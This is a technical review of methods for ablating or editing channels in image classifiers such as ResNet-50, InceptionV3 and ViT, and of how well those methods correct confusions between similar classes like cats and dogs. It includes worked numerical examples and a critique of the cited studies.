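A pruning experiment by the same researchers supports this reading. They could remove the bottom 74% of the channels in InceptionV3's last convolutional block, about 1,500 of 2,048, without a noticeable loss. In a later version of the paper, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues report a mean average precision of 0.500 before and 0.498 after, where 1 is perfect. (They also write there that they removed channels "in descending order of importance", which seems to be a mistake, since both versions present the experiment as a test of removing unimportant channels.)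 With so many dispensable channels at the bottom of the heatmap, removing almost any selection of them would probably have left performance unchanged.

Some of these channels look wrong to a human viewer. One always responded in the bottom left corner of the image, and another along the border. But a channel that responds the same way to every photograph acts like a constant bias, so it cannot make the network classify one shark differently from another.

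Unchanged overall performance could also hide a change in the two shark classes, which make up only 100 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images.

The students were better at spotting the confused pair. Another view in the tool takes the most active channels for each of two images and divides the number they share by the number in either set. All nine students concluded from this view that the two sharks were the most easily confused classes. But a large overlap shows only that many channels respond to both sharks, not which of those channels favour "tiger shark" over "great white shark".

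The later version of the paper states that the tool measures how strongly channels respond to classes, not how they affect later layers. The tool also uses absolute values, taken before the ReLU by default, so a channel with a large negative value looks highly responsive even though the ReLU then sets that value to zero. The researchers saw no clear difference in the displays when they used values from after the ReLU.

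### Neurons shared by two classes

The nearest case of removing units shared by a pair comes from sound. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* examines a transformer, a different kind of network from a convolutional classifier, which had learned from audio recordings without labels. The researchers chose neurons by how often they were active on each class. If $P_c$ is the share of class $c$'s recordings on which a neuron has a positive activation, they computed

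$$\tilde P_c = \frac{P_c}{\sum_{c'} P_{c'}} , \qquad H = -\sum_c \tilde P_c \log \tilde P_c .$$

A low entropy $H$ means the neuron is active mainly on a few classes. With ten music genres, a neuron active equally often on all of them has an entropy of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. One active equally often on classical music and jazz, and never on the others, has an entropy of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The researchers kept neurons with very low entropy, then took those most often active on each genre. The measure ignores the strength of the activation, so an activation of 0.01 counts the same as one of 10.

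Classical music and jazz, which the model had classified perfectly, shared more of these neurons than other pairs of genres. Silencing the 26 shared neurons improved the model's results on country and pop, which the paper attributes to less reliance on those neurons. If that explanation is right, the corrected recordings should mostly be ones that the model had misclassified as classical or jazz. The data set has only 100 recordings per genre, so the improvement could come from only a few recordings.

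Silencing 26 random neurons changed nothing, but the model has 36,864 neurons, so most sets of 26 would probably have no visible effect. A stricter control would be to silence 26 neurons specific to other genres.

The same study found the opposite result in a set of acted speech recordings, where anger and happiness shared 22 neurons, perhaps because both emotions involve energetic speech. Silencing these neurons lowered accuracy on both emotions and changed it only slightly on the others. The researchers had chosen neurons the same way in the earlier case, where other classes gained, so knowing which classes activated the neurons was not enough to predict the effect of silencing them.

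### Equal responses with opposite effects

An invented example shows why a response doesn't reveal the direction of an effect. Two channels in the last layer both average 1.0 on cats and 1.2 on dogs, but their weights differ:

| Channel | Weight for "dog" | Weight for "cat" | Change in the dog-minus-cat margin when zeroed on an average cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 |

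Any method based only on responses would treat P and Q as identical. When the network mistakes a cat for a dog, removing P shifts the output towards "cat", while removing Q makes the mistake worse. Removing both leaves the margin between "cat" and "dog" unchanged but lowers both logits by 0.8, which could make "deer" the top prediction.

Q supports "cat" although it responds slightly more to dogs. This can happen because training adjusts all the weights together, and Q may offset another channel that pushes the classifier too far toward "dog".

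A last-layer channel that responds to dogs and hardly ever to cats probably supports "dog" over "cat". A strong response is therefore a more useful guide when two classes have little in common, as with faces and scenes. In a confused pair, many of the most active channels are likely to respond to both classes because they detect shared features, such as fur or a muzzle. A researcher can't tell from these activations which class a channel favours, and has to calculate the channel's contribution to each logit or remove the channel and measure the change in both logits.

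## Removing groups chosen by their effect on the output

The most direct way to tell channels P and Q apart is to remove each one in turn and record how the output changes. Estimating every channel's contribution from gradients is quicker.

### Ranking channels by the accuracy they cost

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed channels from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 classifier trained on the 365 scene classes of Places. For each class, they zeroed each of the layer's 512 channels in turn, measured how much accuracy on that class fell, and ranked the channels by the drop. They then zeroed groups of channels from the top or bottom of the ranking, without retraining.

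"Accuracy" here means how well the network separates one class from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing would score 50%. Bau and colleagues ranked the channels on training images and tested the groups on separate validation images, so that channels that ranked highly by luck would not inflate the accuracy losses.

For "ski resort", the four most important channels detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

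| Channels removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Other scenes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important channels reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

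The balanced score understates the losses. If the score averages the share of ski resorts the network recognises and the share of other scenes it rejects, and the network rejects nearly all other scenes, then 81.4% means the network recognised about 63% of the ski resorts. By the same calculation, it recognised about 28% without the top four channels and about 7% without the top 20.

The 0.7-point fall in overall accuracy also includes losses in classes other than "ski resort". Summed over the 365 classes, it is a net loss of about 255 points, and "ski resort" can account for at most 100 of them. Even allowing for rounding, the other classes together must have lost well over 100 points. Bau and colleagues don't list these classes, but they are likely to be scenes with snow and mountains. Places also has a "ski slope" class, and a snow channel probably supports both it and "ski resort". Removing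 the channel would then hurt both classes without doing much to separate them.

The lowest-ranked channels may be more useful for correcting errors such as ski resorts mistaken for another class. Bau and colleagues found that removing some of the least important channels raised accuracy on "ski resort", so a few channels seem to hinder recognition of that class.

Ranking channels by removing them one at a time can miss channels that compensate for each other. Zhou and colleagues partly avoided this by choosing channels greedily. They removed the channel whose removal lowered a class's accuracy most, tested the remaining channels with that one gone, and repeated. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, removing the first five channels lowered a class's accuracy by about 28% on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random sets had almost no effect. The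 drops may be somewhat exaggerated, because they appear to have chosen and tested the channels on the same validation images. Greedy selection also fails when two channels fully compensate for each other, since removing either one first has no effect.

Bau and colleagues also altered a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a bedroom. The alteration weakened the responses of the snow, mountain, house and tree channels and strengthened those of the bed, head and sofa channels. Across 1,000 adversarially altered images, the channels that changed most were those important to the original class or the new one.

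Zeroing channels can remove evidence for the current class, or remove a channel that lowers the rival's logit, but it can't add evidence for the rival, such as a bed that isn't in the image. This limitation matters less for a confused pair, because the rival already has a high logit.

### Contributions from Integrated Gradients

Testing every channel by removing it takes one run of the network per channel for each image. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the contributions of all channels at once. Their method, CODEC, then searches for sets of channels that contribute together.

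The simplest estimate multiplies an activation by its gradient, as Hesse and colleagues did to measure relevance. For an activation $h_j$ and a chosen output $y$,

$$\text{ActGrad}_j = h_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j} .$$

Gradient-based scores go wrong where the output has levelled off. Suppose again that two channels each have an activation of 1, and that a later part of the network outputs their sum, capped at 1. A small change to either channel leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero and both channels get a score of zero, even though removing both would reduce the output to zero.

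Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image, such as a black one, and blends gradually into the real photograph as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1. The contribution of an activation is

$$C_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}\,\frac{d h_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha .$$

Melander and colleagues approximate the integral with ten steps. If the two channels in the example rise together from 0 to 1, the output rises for the first half of the path and then stays flat. Each channel gets a contribution of 0.5, so Integrated Gradients would identify a pair that both single ablation and greedy choice would miss.

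The two contributions add up to 1, which is the whole output. This property, called completeness, holds in general:

$$\sum_j C_j = y(x) - y(x') ,$$

where $x$ is the photograph and $x'$ the baseline. But a contribution is not a prediction of what happens when one channel is removed. Each channel in the example has a contribution of 0.5, and removing either one alone changes nothing.

For the output $y$, Melander and colleagues use the top logit, meaning the logit of whichever class the network predicts. This requires no labels. For a cat that the network calls a dog, the contributions therefore describe the evidence for "dog". They then add up the contributions at all positions $p$ of a channel $c$ to get one value per channel:

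$$C_c = \sum_p C_{c,p} .$$

They computed these values at successive blocks of ResNet-50 for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. (A block is a short group of layers, and this network has 16.) At every depth, fewer channels had large contributions than had large activations. This means many active channels contributed little to the network's decision.

In early blocks, a channel that strongly raised the top logit at some positions usually also strongly lowered it at others. The two effects were less closely linked in later blocks. Zeroing an early channel therefore removes both effects at once, and their balance may differ between images, which is another reason to expect erratic results.

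### Finding sets of channels that act together

CODEC finds its groups with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few reusable patterns. The input is a list $\mathbf{c}$ of the channels' contributions on one image, and Melander and colleagues keep only the positive ones. The autoencoder converts the list into a set of loadings $\mathbf{z}$, sets every loading below a threshold of 0.9 to zero, and rebuilds the list as

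$$\hat{\mathbf{c}} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} .$$

Training minimises the squared error $\lVert \mathbf{c} - \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z} \rVert^2$ between an image's channel contributions $\mathbf{c}$ and their reconstruction $\mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, with a small penalty on the size of the entries in $\mathbf{D}$. Each column of $\mathbf{D}$ is a "mode", which gives every channel a weight of zero or more. For example, a mode with large weights on channels 12, 80 and 301 describes three channels that often support the prediction together. A mode's loading, its entry in $\mathbf{z}$, is how strongly the mode is present in an image. The standard version starts with three times as many modes as channels, and its reconstructions captured 85% of the variation in contributions on average.

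Researchers use class labels only to pick a mode. For "black widow", for example, Melander and colleagues label each of 50,000 images 1 if it shows a black widow and 0 otherwise. They correlate these labels with each mode's loadings and take the mode with the highest correlation. Its channels, ordered by weight, are the candidates for removal. The ablation zeroes ordinary ResNet-50 channels, whereas other methods edit an autoencoder's features directly.

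The contribution modes were more closely related to classes than single channels were. In the middle of the network, they were also more closely related to classes than the modes Melander and colleagues got by training autoencoders on activations.

### Ablation and preservation in ResNet-50

Melander and colleagues tested modes for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They removed a growing percentage of channels and tracked what share of the original accuracy remained on the target class and on another class chosen at random. Each block's score is the area between the two accuracy curves divided by the area under the other class's curve. The score is 0 if accuracy falls equally on both classes, and approaches 1 if it collapses immediately on the target class but stays intact on the other.

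Contribution modes did better than activation modes on this test and needed fewer channels to eliminate the target class. Both methods used the same kind of autoencoder and the same rule for picking a mode, but one autoencoder learned from contributions and the other from activations. This result is consistent with the idea that many channels respond to a class without affecting the decision.

In the "black widow" example, ablating 2% of the salient channels from the two modes most correlated with the class greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. If the 2% is a share of all the channels in a block, it would be about 20 channels in a block of 1,024.

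But a randomly chosen other class is a weak check on side effects. ImageNet has five other spider classes, including "tarantula" and "wolf spider", so the chance of drawing one of them is about 0.5%. Some of the channels used to recognize black widows may respond to eight legs or to webs. Removing these would also make the model worse at recognizing other spiders, but testing it on a class such as "school bus" would not reveal this.

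The images used to choose channels also seem to overlap with those used to test them. Melander and colleagues picked the modes using the 50,000 validation images and drew the test images from the same set, which has only 50 per class. This probably inflates the results a little, but it is unlikely to explain why the contribution modes did better than the activation modes, which had the same advantage.

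The preservation test reverses the ablation by keeping only the mode's channels and zeroing the rest of the layer. The resulting networks classified the target class accurately and misclassified almost everything else. This does not by itself show that the channels are sufficient for the class, because a network that labelled every photograph "black widow" would also be right on all black widows and wrong on everything else. Ruling this out requires knowing how often other images receive the label. The balanced score of Bau and colleagues includes that rate, and a network that gave every image the same label would score 50% on it. Their 77.7% with 20 channels left is therefore clearer evidence that a few channels can be enough.

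In a broader test, Melander and colleagues combined all modes whose loadings correlated above 0.2 with dog images of any breed. Removing the top channels from the last few blocks eliminated the network's ability to classify dogs and left other classes largely unaffected. Such an ablation would probably stop ResNet-50 from labeling cats as dogs, but only because the network would hardly label anything a dog, which makes the ablation useless for steering.

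The ablations became much more effective between blocks 6 and 7. Melander and colleagues suggest that the network may start to represent meaning differently at this depth. Another possible explanation is the design of ResNet-50. If the numbering starts at 0, as it does elsewhere in the paper, block 7 is where the number of channels doubles from 512 to 1,024 and the grids halve in width and height. Ablating the same percentage of channels then removes twice as many, each covering the image more coarsely. Repeating the test with a fixed number of channels could help distinguish the two explanations.

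The autoencoder's settings mattered less. Melander and colleagues varied the number of modes, the threshold, the penalty, the encoder's size and the random starting point. The ablations stayed about as specific to their target class whichever settings were used, and were always more specific in deeper blocks.

### Weaker effects in a vision transformer

Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks that represents each patch of an image as a list of numbers. They treated each patch as a position and each entry in the list as a channel. They used the probability of the predicted class as the target instead of its logit. They ran six trials per layer, and in each trial they drew ten target classes, paired each with another class at random and tested ten images per class.

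The ablations were less effective than in ResNet-50 overall, and the effect depended on where the researchers made them:

| What they ablated | Result |
|---|---|
| The output of a whole block | Clear damage to the target class, especially in late blocks |
| Hidden units of a block's MLP, a small fully connected network | Weaker damage, falling close to zero in the last blocks |
| The output of a block's attention heads | Weakest, with some effect in the deepest blocks |

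The last two effects were bound to be small, since removing a block's entire MLP or all of its attention heads lowered performance by only about 10%. The drop was this small because each block adds its result to a running total that carries information from earlier blocks. Melander and colleagues also caution that summing over patches may not suit a transformer, which, unlike a convolution, does not treat all positions alike.

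The activation modes more surprisingly hurt other classes more than the target class when whole-block outputs were ablated in the deeper half of ViT-B, even though the removed channels were the ones associated with the target class's activations. These channels may be active on the class and still lower its score. This real network showed the same mismatch between response and effect that separates the invented channels P and Q.

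### Ranking channels by a cat's tail

*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* shows how much the choice of channels can matter when a large share of a layer is removed. Its ranking comes from a single photograph of a Birman cat with the tail marked by hand. For each channel of the last feature layer, the method sends the channel's activations backwards through the frozen network to produce an image $V_c$, which shows what the channel carries about the photograph. The score is the share of this image's energy, meaning its squared pixel values, that falls on the tail $R$:

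$$\text{ECR}_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} \lVert V_c(p) \rVert^2}{\sum_{p} \lVert V_c(p) \rVert^2} .$$

The study then applied the same ranking to every Birman in the test set. It zeroed channels in three orders and averaged the probability of "Birman" over the images. The values for random order are averages over 50 random orders.

| Channels removed | Highest tail share first | Random order | Lowest tail share first |
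|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

With 70% of the channels removed in random order, the network still gave "Birman" an average probability of 0.83, which shows how redundant the layer is. With the same share removed, the probability was 0.22 lower than this when the tail channels were removed first, and 0.05 higher when they were removed last.

It is less clear that the tail itself matters. The score ranks channels by where they carry information. It includes no class logit or measured effect on the output, so only the ablation tests the channels' influence. Channels with a high tail share could also be more active than the others or have larger weights for "Birman". Useful comparisons would be a ranking based on the face or the background, and random groups matched for activity.

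The ranking did transfer from one photograph to the rest of the class, which is encouraging because steering has to work on many images. But the experiment used only one reference image, one body part and one class. The data set, Oxford-IIIT Pet, has 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and the experiment tracked only the probability of "Birman". Steering from Birman to Ragdoll, a very similar breed, would require the lost probability to go to Ragdoll, but it may have spread over many breeds instead.

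### From one logit to the difference between two

None of these tests measured whether a channel helps distinguish two particular classes. A channel can be essential for recognising dogs without helping to tell them from cats. Bau and colleagues compared one class with all the others, CODEC scored the top logit, and the tail ranking did not use the logits.

Take again a cat with logits of 5.0 for dog, 4.6 for cat and 4.1 for deer, and suppose that the following last-layer channels contribute nothing to "deer":

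| Channel | Contribution to "dog" | Contribution to "cat" | Contribution to the margin | Prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 | Deer |
| Muzzle | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 | Cat |
| Collar | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Cat |
| Whisker | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.5 | Dog |

When channels are scored by their contribution to the top logit, "dog", the fur channel ranks first. Removing it lowers the "dog" and "cat" logits almost equally, so "dog" stays on top. Removing the collar channel would correct the mistake, but its score is zero because it lowers "cat" rather than raising "dog". The whisker channel has a positive score, so a researcher might remove it too, which would make the network more confident in the wrong answer.

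Keeping only positive contributions makes sense when the goal is to suppress a class, because removing a channel with a negative contribution would raise the class's logit. But it discards the information about which channels oppose the prediction, so a researcher can't tell from CODEC's modes that a channel supporting "dog" on one image counts against it on another.

The obvious change is to use the margin as the target:

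$$y = z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} .$$

Gradients and integrals of a difference are the differences of the gradients and integrals, so each channel's contribution becomes

$$C_c(z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}}) = C_c(z_{\text{dog}}) - C_c(z_{\text{cat}}) .$$

Positive values mark channels that push the decision towards "dog", and negative values mark those that push it towards "cat".

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) already used a comparative target, measuring which internal units influenced the difference between a network's outputs for "sports car" and "convertible". The two most influential units highlighted what was distinctive about the type of car, while an explanation without this comparison also highlighted features common to all cars. The method subtracts probabilities, so a third class can change the result. With logits of 2 for dog, 1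 for cat and 2 for deer, the dog and cat probabilities differ by 0.27. If the deer logit falls to 0, that difference grows to 0.42, even though the dog and cat logits haven't changed and still differ by 1.

Melander and colleagues also computed contributions to the difference between the two highest-scoring predictions. These were about as sparse as the contributions to the top logit, and the autoencoder reconstructed them just as well in the four layers examined. They suggest that such targets could support a similar causal analysis, but they report no ablation based on them. The adaptation to a confused pair proposed below is therefore untested.

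The target would have to stay the same on every image. If it were the highest prediction minus the second highest, it would be dog minus cat on a misclassified cat, cat minus dog on a correctly classified one, and perhaps dog minus fox on another image. The sign of a channel's contribution would change with the order of the classes, so averaging the values across images would not be meaningful.

The researcher would also need a different rule for picking a mode. The mode most correlated with dogs is present in most images of real dogs, so removing it would do the most damage to their classification. A better candidate would add a lot to the margin of misclassified cats but little to that of real dogs, for example 0.5 for the cats and 0.1 for the dogs. Removing a group that adds 0.5 for the cats and 2.0 for the dogs would lower the dogs' margin four times as much as the cats'. The autoencoder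 could still learn from positive contributions alone, as long as the researcher checked the signed values of the chosen channels on both kinds of images.

The baseline should match the ablation as well. In the last layer, Integrated Gradients along a path from a baseline image gives a channel the contribution $d_c\,(a_c - a'_c)$, where $d_c$ is its weight for "dog" minus its weight for "cat", and $a_c$ and $a'_c$ are its average activations on the photograph and the baseline. Zeroing the channel removes $d_c\,a_c$ from the margin. The two are equal only if the channel has zero average activation on the baseline, and even a black image can activate some channels because of the biases. Melander and colleagues also describe a path within the layer, but that path also starts from the activations on the baseline image. To avoid the mismatch, the researcher would have to start it from zero activations.

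Melander and colleagues took about 0.29 seconds per image to compute contributions with ten steps for all 16 blocks of ResNet-50, so 2,000 photographs of cats and dogs would take only about ten minutes. The researcher could then zero the most promising groups on new images and measure every logit again. This step is essential in earlier layers, where the researcher can't tell from the contributions how much the remaining channels will compensate.

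## Interventions aimed at confused classes

No published study of image classifiers appears to have ablated a group of channels to correct a specific pair of confused classes and reported how often each class was mistaken for the other. The closest experiments either target confused classes and then train the network further, or suppress features in a trained network without choosing a rival class.

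Some older work treats a frequent mistake as a software bug to repair. *Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) picks out a small number of weights that affect the error, then searches for better values using particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move towards the best ones found so far. This cut the most frequent type of misclassification in a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5%. The same percentage reduction would remove about 30 of the 110 errors in which the invented classifier calls a cat a dog.

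Weights that contribute to a confusion can also matter for images the network classifies correctly, so a repair may introduce new errors. *NeuRecover* (2022) tries to limit these by using the network's training history to find weights that can be changed without harming correct predictions. *Repairing Group-Level Errors for DNNs Using Weighted Regularization* (2022) targets chosen pairs of classes by reweighting them during retraining or prediction. Its corrected images include two dogs that the original network had classified as cats, but reducing a pair's confusion could lower accuracy. The paper reports each pair's confusion as an average over both directions, which doesn't show how often each class is mistaken for the other.

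### Removing misleading concepts

A concept bottleneck model scores an image on named concepts, such as "black and white stripes", and computes the class scores from those concept scores alone, so a researcher can see which concepts support a wrong answer. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) built such a model as a simplified copy of part of an ordinary classifier, removed harmful concepts from the copy, and trained the original network to imitate the edited copy.

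The method first counts how often the network confuses each pair of classes on validation images, then collects the classes from the most confused pairs. For NFResNet50, a convolutional network trained on 102 kinds of flowers, this gave seven classes, including bougainvillea, sweet pea and sword lily. The later steps treat these classes as one set and ignore how they were paired.

To score the concepts, Xiong and colleagues extracted visual patterns from one of the network's hidden layers and had a language model write short descriptions of features that might identify each class. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, then measured how well the patterns fit each description. With $s_j$ for the score of concept $j$ and $W_{k,j}$ for its weight for class $k$, the output of the concept model is

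$$P_k = \sum_j W_{k,j}\,s_j .$$

They fitted the weights so that these outputs matched the original network's outputs for the confused classes.

A concept can cause an error by lowering the score of the true class $t$ or by raising the score of the wrong class $f$. Xiong and colleagues measure both effects with gradients. Because the concept model is linear, their measures reduce to

$$H_j^{\text{true}} = -W_{t,j}\,s_j^2 , \qquad H_j^{\text{wrong}} = W_{f,j}\,s_j^2 .$$

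They sum these values over the validation images, then set each confused class's weights to zero for the highest-ranked concepts from both of its lists. Unlike CODEC, the first measure can detect evidence against the true class, such as that from the invented collar channel.

This removal is more selective than ablation. Xiong and colleagues can delete the link between "fur" and "dog" while keeping the link between "fur" and "cat", whereas ablating a fur channel removes its contribution to both logits. But the classifier may also rely on the deleted link to recognize real dogs. The second measure would not reveal this, because it uses only misclassified images.

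To transfer the correction to the original network, Xiong and colleagues trained it for ten more epochs on the validation images, using target probabilities that combine its original predictions with those of the corrected concept model. For classes outside the confused set, the targets are the original predictions. The concept model determines how the remaining probability is divided among the confused classes, so their total on each image stays the same.

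Accuracy rose in all 24 combinations of network and data set, by between 0.17 and 2.64 percentage points. The largest gain was for NFResNet50 on CIFAR-10, from 80.92% to 83.56%. For two networks, the researchers also ran the whole procedure with randomly chosen concepts removed:

| Network and data set | Before | Random concepts removed | Harmful concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 94.28% | 94.72% | 95.36% |
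| NFResNet50, birds | 62.41% | 62.51% | 62.67% |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 64.63% | 64.75% | 64.94% |
| ViT-Small, flowers | 97.24% | 97.81% | 98.20% |
| ViT-Small, birds | 74.75% | 75.23% | 75.39% |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 69.88% | 69.97% | 70.94% |

Removing random concepts improved accuracy by 0.30 points on average, compared with 0.72 for removing harmful ones. About 40% of the gain therefore doesn't depend on finding the right concepts. This part may come from the extra training on images the network had not used before. Training the network to imitate the concept model with no concepts removed would help check this.

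Xiong and colleagues also counted corrected flower images by class. For GCViT, a vision transformer, 28 of the 51 corrected images involved the selected classes. The original network had wrongly labelled 18 of these "petunia", six "camellia" and four "hibiscus". None of the 28 corrections moved an image from one selected class to another.

This can happen even though the target keeps the total probability of the selected classes fixed. For example, the network might give a flower a probability of 0.50 for "petunia", 0.05 for the other selected classes together and 0.45 for its true class, which is outside the set. If the concept model redistributes the same 0.55 as 0.35 for "petunia" and 0.20 for the others, the true class now has the highest probability. In GCViT, the intervention seems to have reduced a general bias towards a few labels.

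The counts leave out images that the network got right before the intervention and wrong afterwards, so they don't give the error rate in either direction. Accuracy on classes outside the selected set stayed stable and rose slightly overall. The benefit shrank considerably when Xiong and colleagues intervened on all classes at once.

One example involves two selected classes. NFResNet50 labelled an image of a sword lily "bougainvillea". After the method removed the concept "prominent spadix in the center of the flower", the network labelled the image correctly, and the importance of the matching visual pattern fell from 0.11 to 0.05. A spadix is the fleshy spike of an arum, which neither flower has, so the description probably refers to something else in the middle of the flower. Concept names are therefore not always a reliable guide to what the network uses.

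### Orange cats and orange dogs

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does It Look There?*, looked for visual patterns that a ResNet-50 could not easily assign to one class while it trained on CIFAR-10. They took the list of channel activations at each position in the last feature map, grouped these lists into 128 clusters and called each cluster's centre a prototype.

They then examined saved versions of the network from different points in training. Using Grad-CAM, which marks the image regions behind a prediction, they measured how much the network relied on each prototype. They used a regression to relate changes in this reliance to changes in the network's confidence in each class. They called a prototype uncertain if, for example, it supported one class at some points in training and a rival class at others.

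For CIFAR-10, the most influential uncertain prototype was an edge between black and orange regions. It contributed to confusion between orange cats and orange dogs, which can both have such edges. Li and colleagues took 10% of the training images and trained the network for one epoch without the cat and dog images that contained this prototype, then for one epoch on the full 10%. For comparison, they trained the network on the full 10% for both epochs.

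The method was also applied to InceptionV3 and handwritten digits. For the digits, the prototype was the upper-right arc of a 9, which also appears in 4s whose strokes meet at the top.

| | Full set in both epochs | Set without the prototype, then full set |
|---|---|---|
| Errors between cats and dogs | 261.2 ± 30.8 | 238.6 ± 21.9 |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 81.43% ± 2.79 | 84.02% ± 2.70 |
| Errors between 4 and 9 | 12.6 | 10.8 |
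| Accuracy on digits | 99.13% ± 0.29 | 99.11% ± 0.27 |

Both columns describe networks after further training, so the table does not compare one network before and after a correction. The cat–dog result is also weak. If the values are averages over five runs, as in the main digit experiment, the difference of 22.6 errors is about 1.3 times its standard error.

The improvement also extended beyond cats and dogs. On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the higher accuracy means about 259 fewer errors, only about 23 of them between cats and dogs. Errors between those two classes fell by 9%, while all other errors fell by 15%. If the difference is real, it looks more like a general improvement in training than like steering.

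Li and colleagues changed the training data, and the further training could change any weight in the network, so their result can't show what removing channels would do. It could still help researchers choose which channels to remove, because a prototype is a pattern of channel activations. A researcher could find the channels most active in the black-and-orange prototype, calculate what each adds to the margin between "dog" and "cat", and ablate those that push cats towards "dog". This would test much more directly whether the pattern causes the errors.

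The counts for cats and dogs, and for 4 and 9, combine errors in both directions. Li and colleagues separate the directions only for the digits 2 and 7. When they trained a second network on the same digits in a different order, it misclassified more 7s as 2s than the first network did, so the direction of a confusion can depend on chance events in training.

### Weight edits that act like a partial ablation

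*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) came closer to channel ablation by editing the final weights of a trained classifier. Its main experiments use ResNet-18 and Imagenette, a set of ten dissimilar ImageNet classes, including "church", "golf ball" and "petrol pump".

ResNet-18 averages each of its 512 last-layer channels into one number, $x_j$. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on these numbers and, for each class, found the learned feature that responds most strongly to it. The autoencoder also gives a value $c_j$ for how strongly the feature is tied to channel $j$. To suppress a feature with strength $\alpha$, Flovik changes the final weights to

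$$w'_{k,j} = w_{k,j}\,\max(0,\;1-\alpha\lvert c_j\rvert) .$$

The multiplier is the same for every class $k$, so multiplying all of a channel's final weights by 0.4 has the same effect on the logits as multiplying its activation by 0.4. The edit therefore amounts to a partial group ablation. As $\alpha$ increases, channels closely tied to the feature reach zero first, at $\alpha = 1/\lvert c_j\rvert$, while others only become weaker. A permanent edit needs no further training and adds no computation when the classifier runs.

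Because the formula uses absolute values, it also weakens channels with a negative $c_j$, which tend to be less active when the feature is present. Some of these channels may support other classes, so suppressing the "church" feature could also remove evidence for a golf ball.

### The critical suppression threshold

Flovik's critical threshold is the value of $\alpha$ at which the contributions to the true class's logit add up to zero, leaving out the bias. After the edit, this sum is

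$$z'_k(\alpha) = \sum_j w_{k,j}\,\max(0,\;1-\alpha\lvert c_j\rvert)\,x_j .$$

As long as no channel has reached zero, the maximum can be dropped, and the sum falls in a straight line:

$$z'_k(\alpha) = z_k - \alpha R_k , \qquad R_k = \sum_j \lvert c_j\rvert\,w_{k,j}\,x_j .$$

Setting this to zero gives

$$\alpha_{\text{crit}} \approx \frac{z_k}{R_k} .$$

A high threshold means that the logit does not depend much on the channels tied to the feature. Take an invented image with three channels and no biases:

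| Channel | $\lvert c_j\rvert$ | Contribution to "church" | Contribution to "golf ball" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 4.0 | 2.5 |

Here $R$ is 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the estimated threshold is 4.0/1.75 ≈ 2.3. But channel 1 reaches zero at $\alpha = 2$, after which the "church" logit falls more slowly, so the exact threshold is 4.0. Flovik therefore also calculates the threshold numerically, by trying many values of $\alpha$ and finding where the sum changes sign.

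Flovik describes the simple estimate as a lower bound. It is guaranteed to be one only if every channel that has reached zero supported the class. The straight-line formula keeps subtracting from a channel after it has reached zero. This makes the estimate too low if the channel supported the class, but can make it too high if the channel opposed it.

A larger problem for steering is that a logit of zero has no special meaning. Adding 5 to every logit would leave all predictions the same but move the threshold. What matters is when a rival's logit becomes higher, and the edit changes that logit too. For a confused pair, a more useful threshold would start from the margin $m$, including the biases:

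$$\alpha_{\text{flip}} \approx \frac{m}{\sum_j \lvert c_j\rvert\,(w_{A,j}-w_{B,j})\,x_j} ,$$

where $A$ is the predicted class and $B$ the rival. In the example, the margin is 1.5 and the sum below the line is 1.25, so the prediction flips at $\alpha = 1.2$. Both logits are then 1.9. Flovik's threshold of 4.0 is more than three times as high.

In ResNet-18, the numerical threshold closely matched the strength at which accuracy on a class fell to 50%. This may be because Imagenette's classes have little in common, so no other class had a high logit. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, predictions typically changed well before the logit reached zero. The same would probably happen in ResNet-18 with two similar classes.

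### What the weight edits changed

Flovik tried the method on a photograph with both a church and a golf ball, which ResNet-18 had labelled "church". Suppressing the "church" feature changed the prediction to "golf ball", and so did strengthening the "golf ball" feature. The prediction flipped between two chosen classes, but the photograph contains both objects, so the network only had to switch from one correct label to the other.

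On the whole test set, suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left the other classes relatively unaffected. The same happened in ViT-B/16. Two other methods, one that edits weights and one that shifts activations, did about equally well. Like CODEC's removal of dogs, however, this eliminates a class rather than steering between classes, and lowering the bias of the "church" logit far enough would have the same effect.

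Flovik plots how predictions for church photographs spread over the other classes as $\alpha$ rises, but does not discuss which classes replace "church". For a confused pair, the replacement class would be the most important part of the result.

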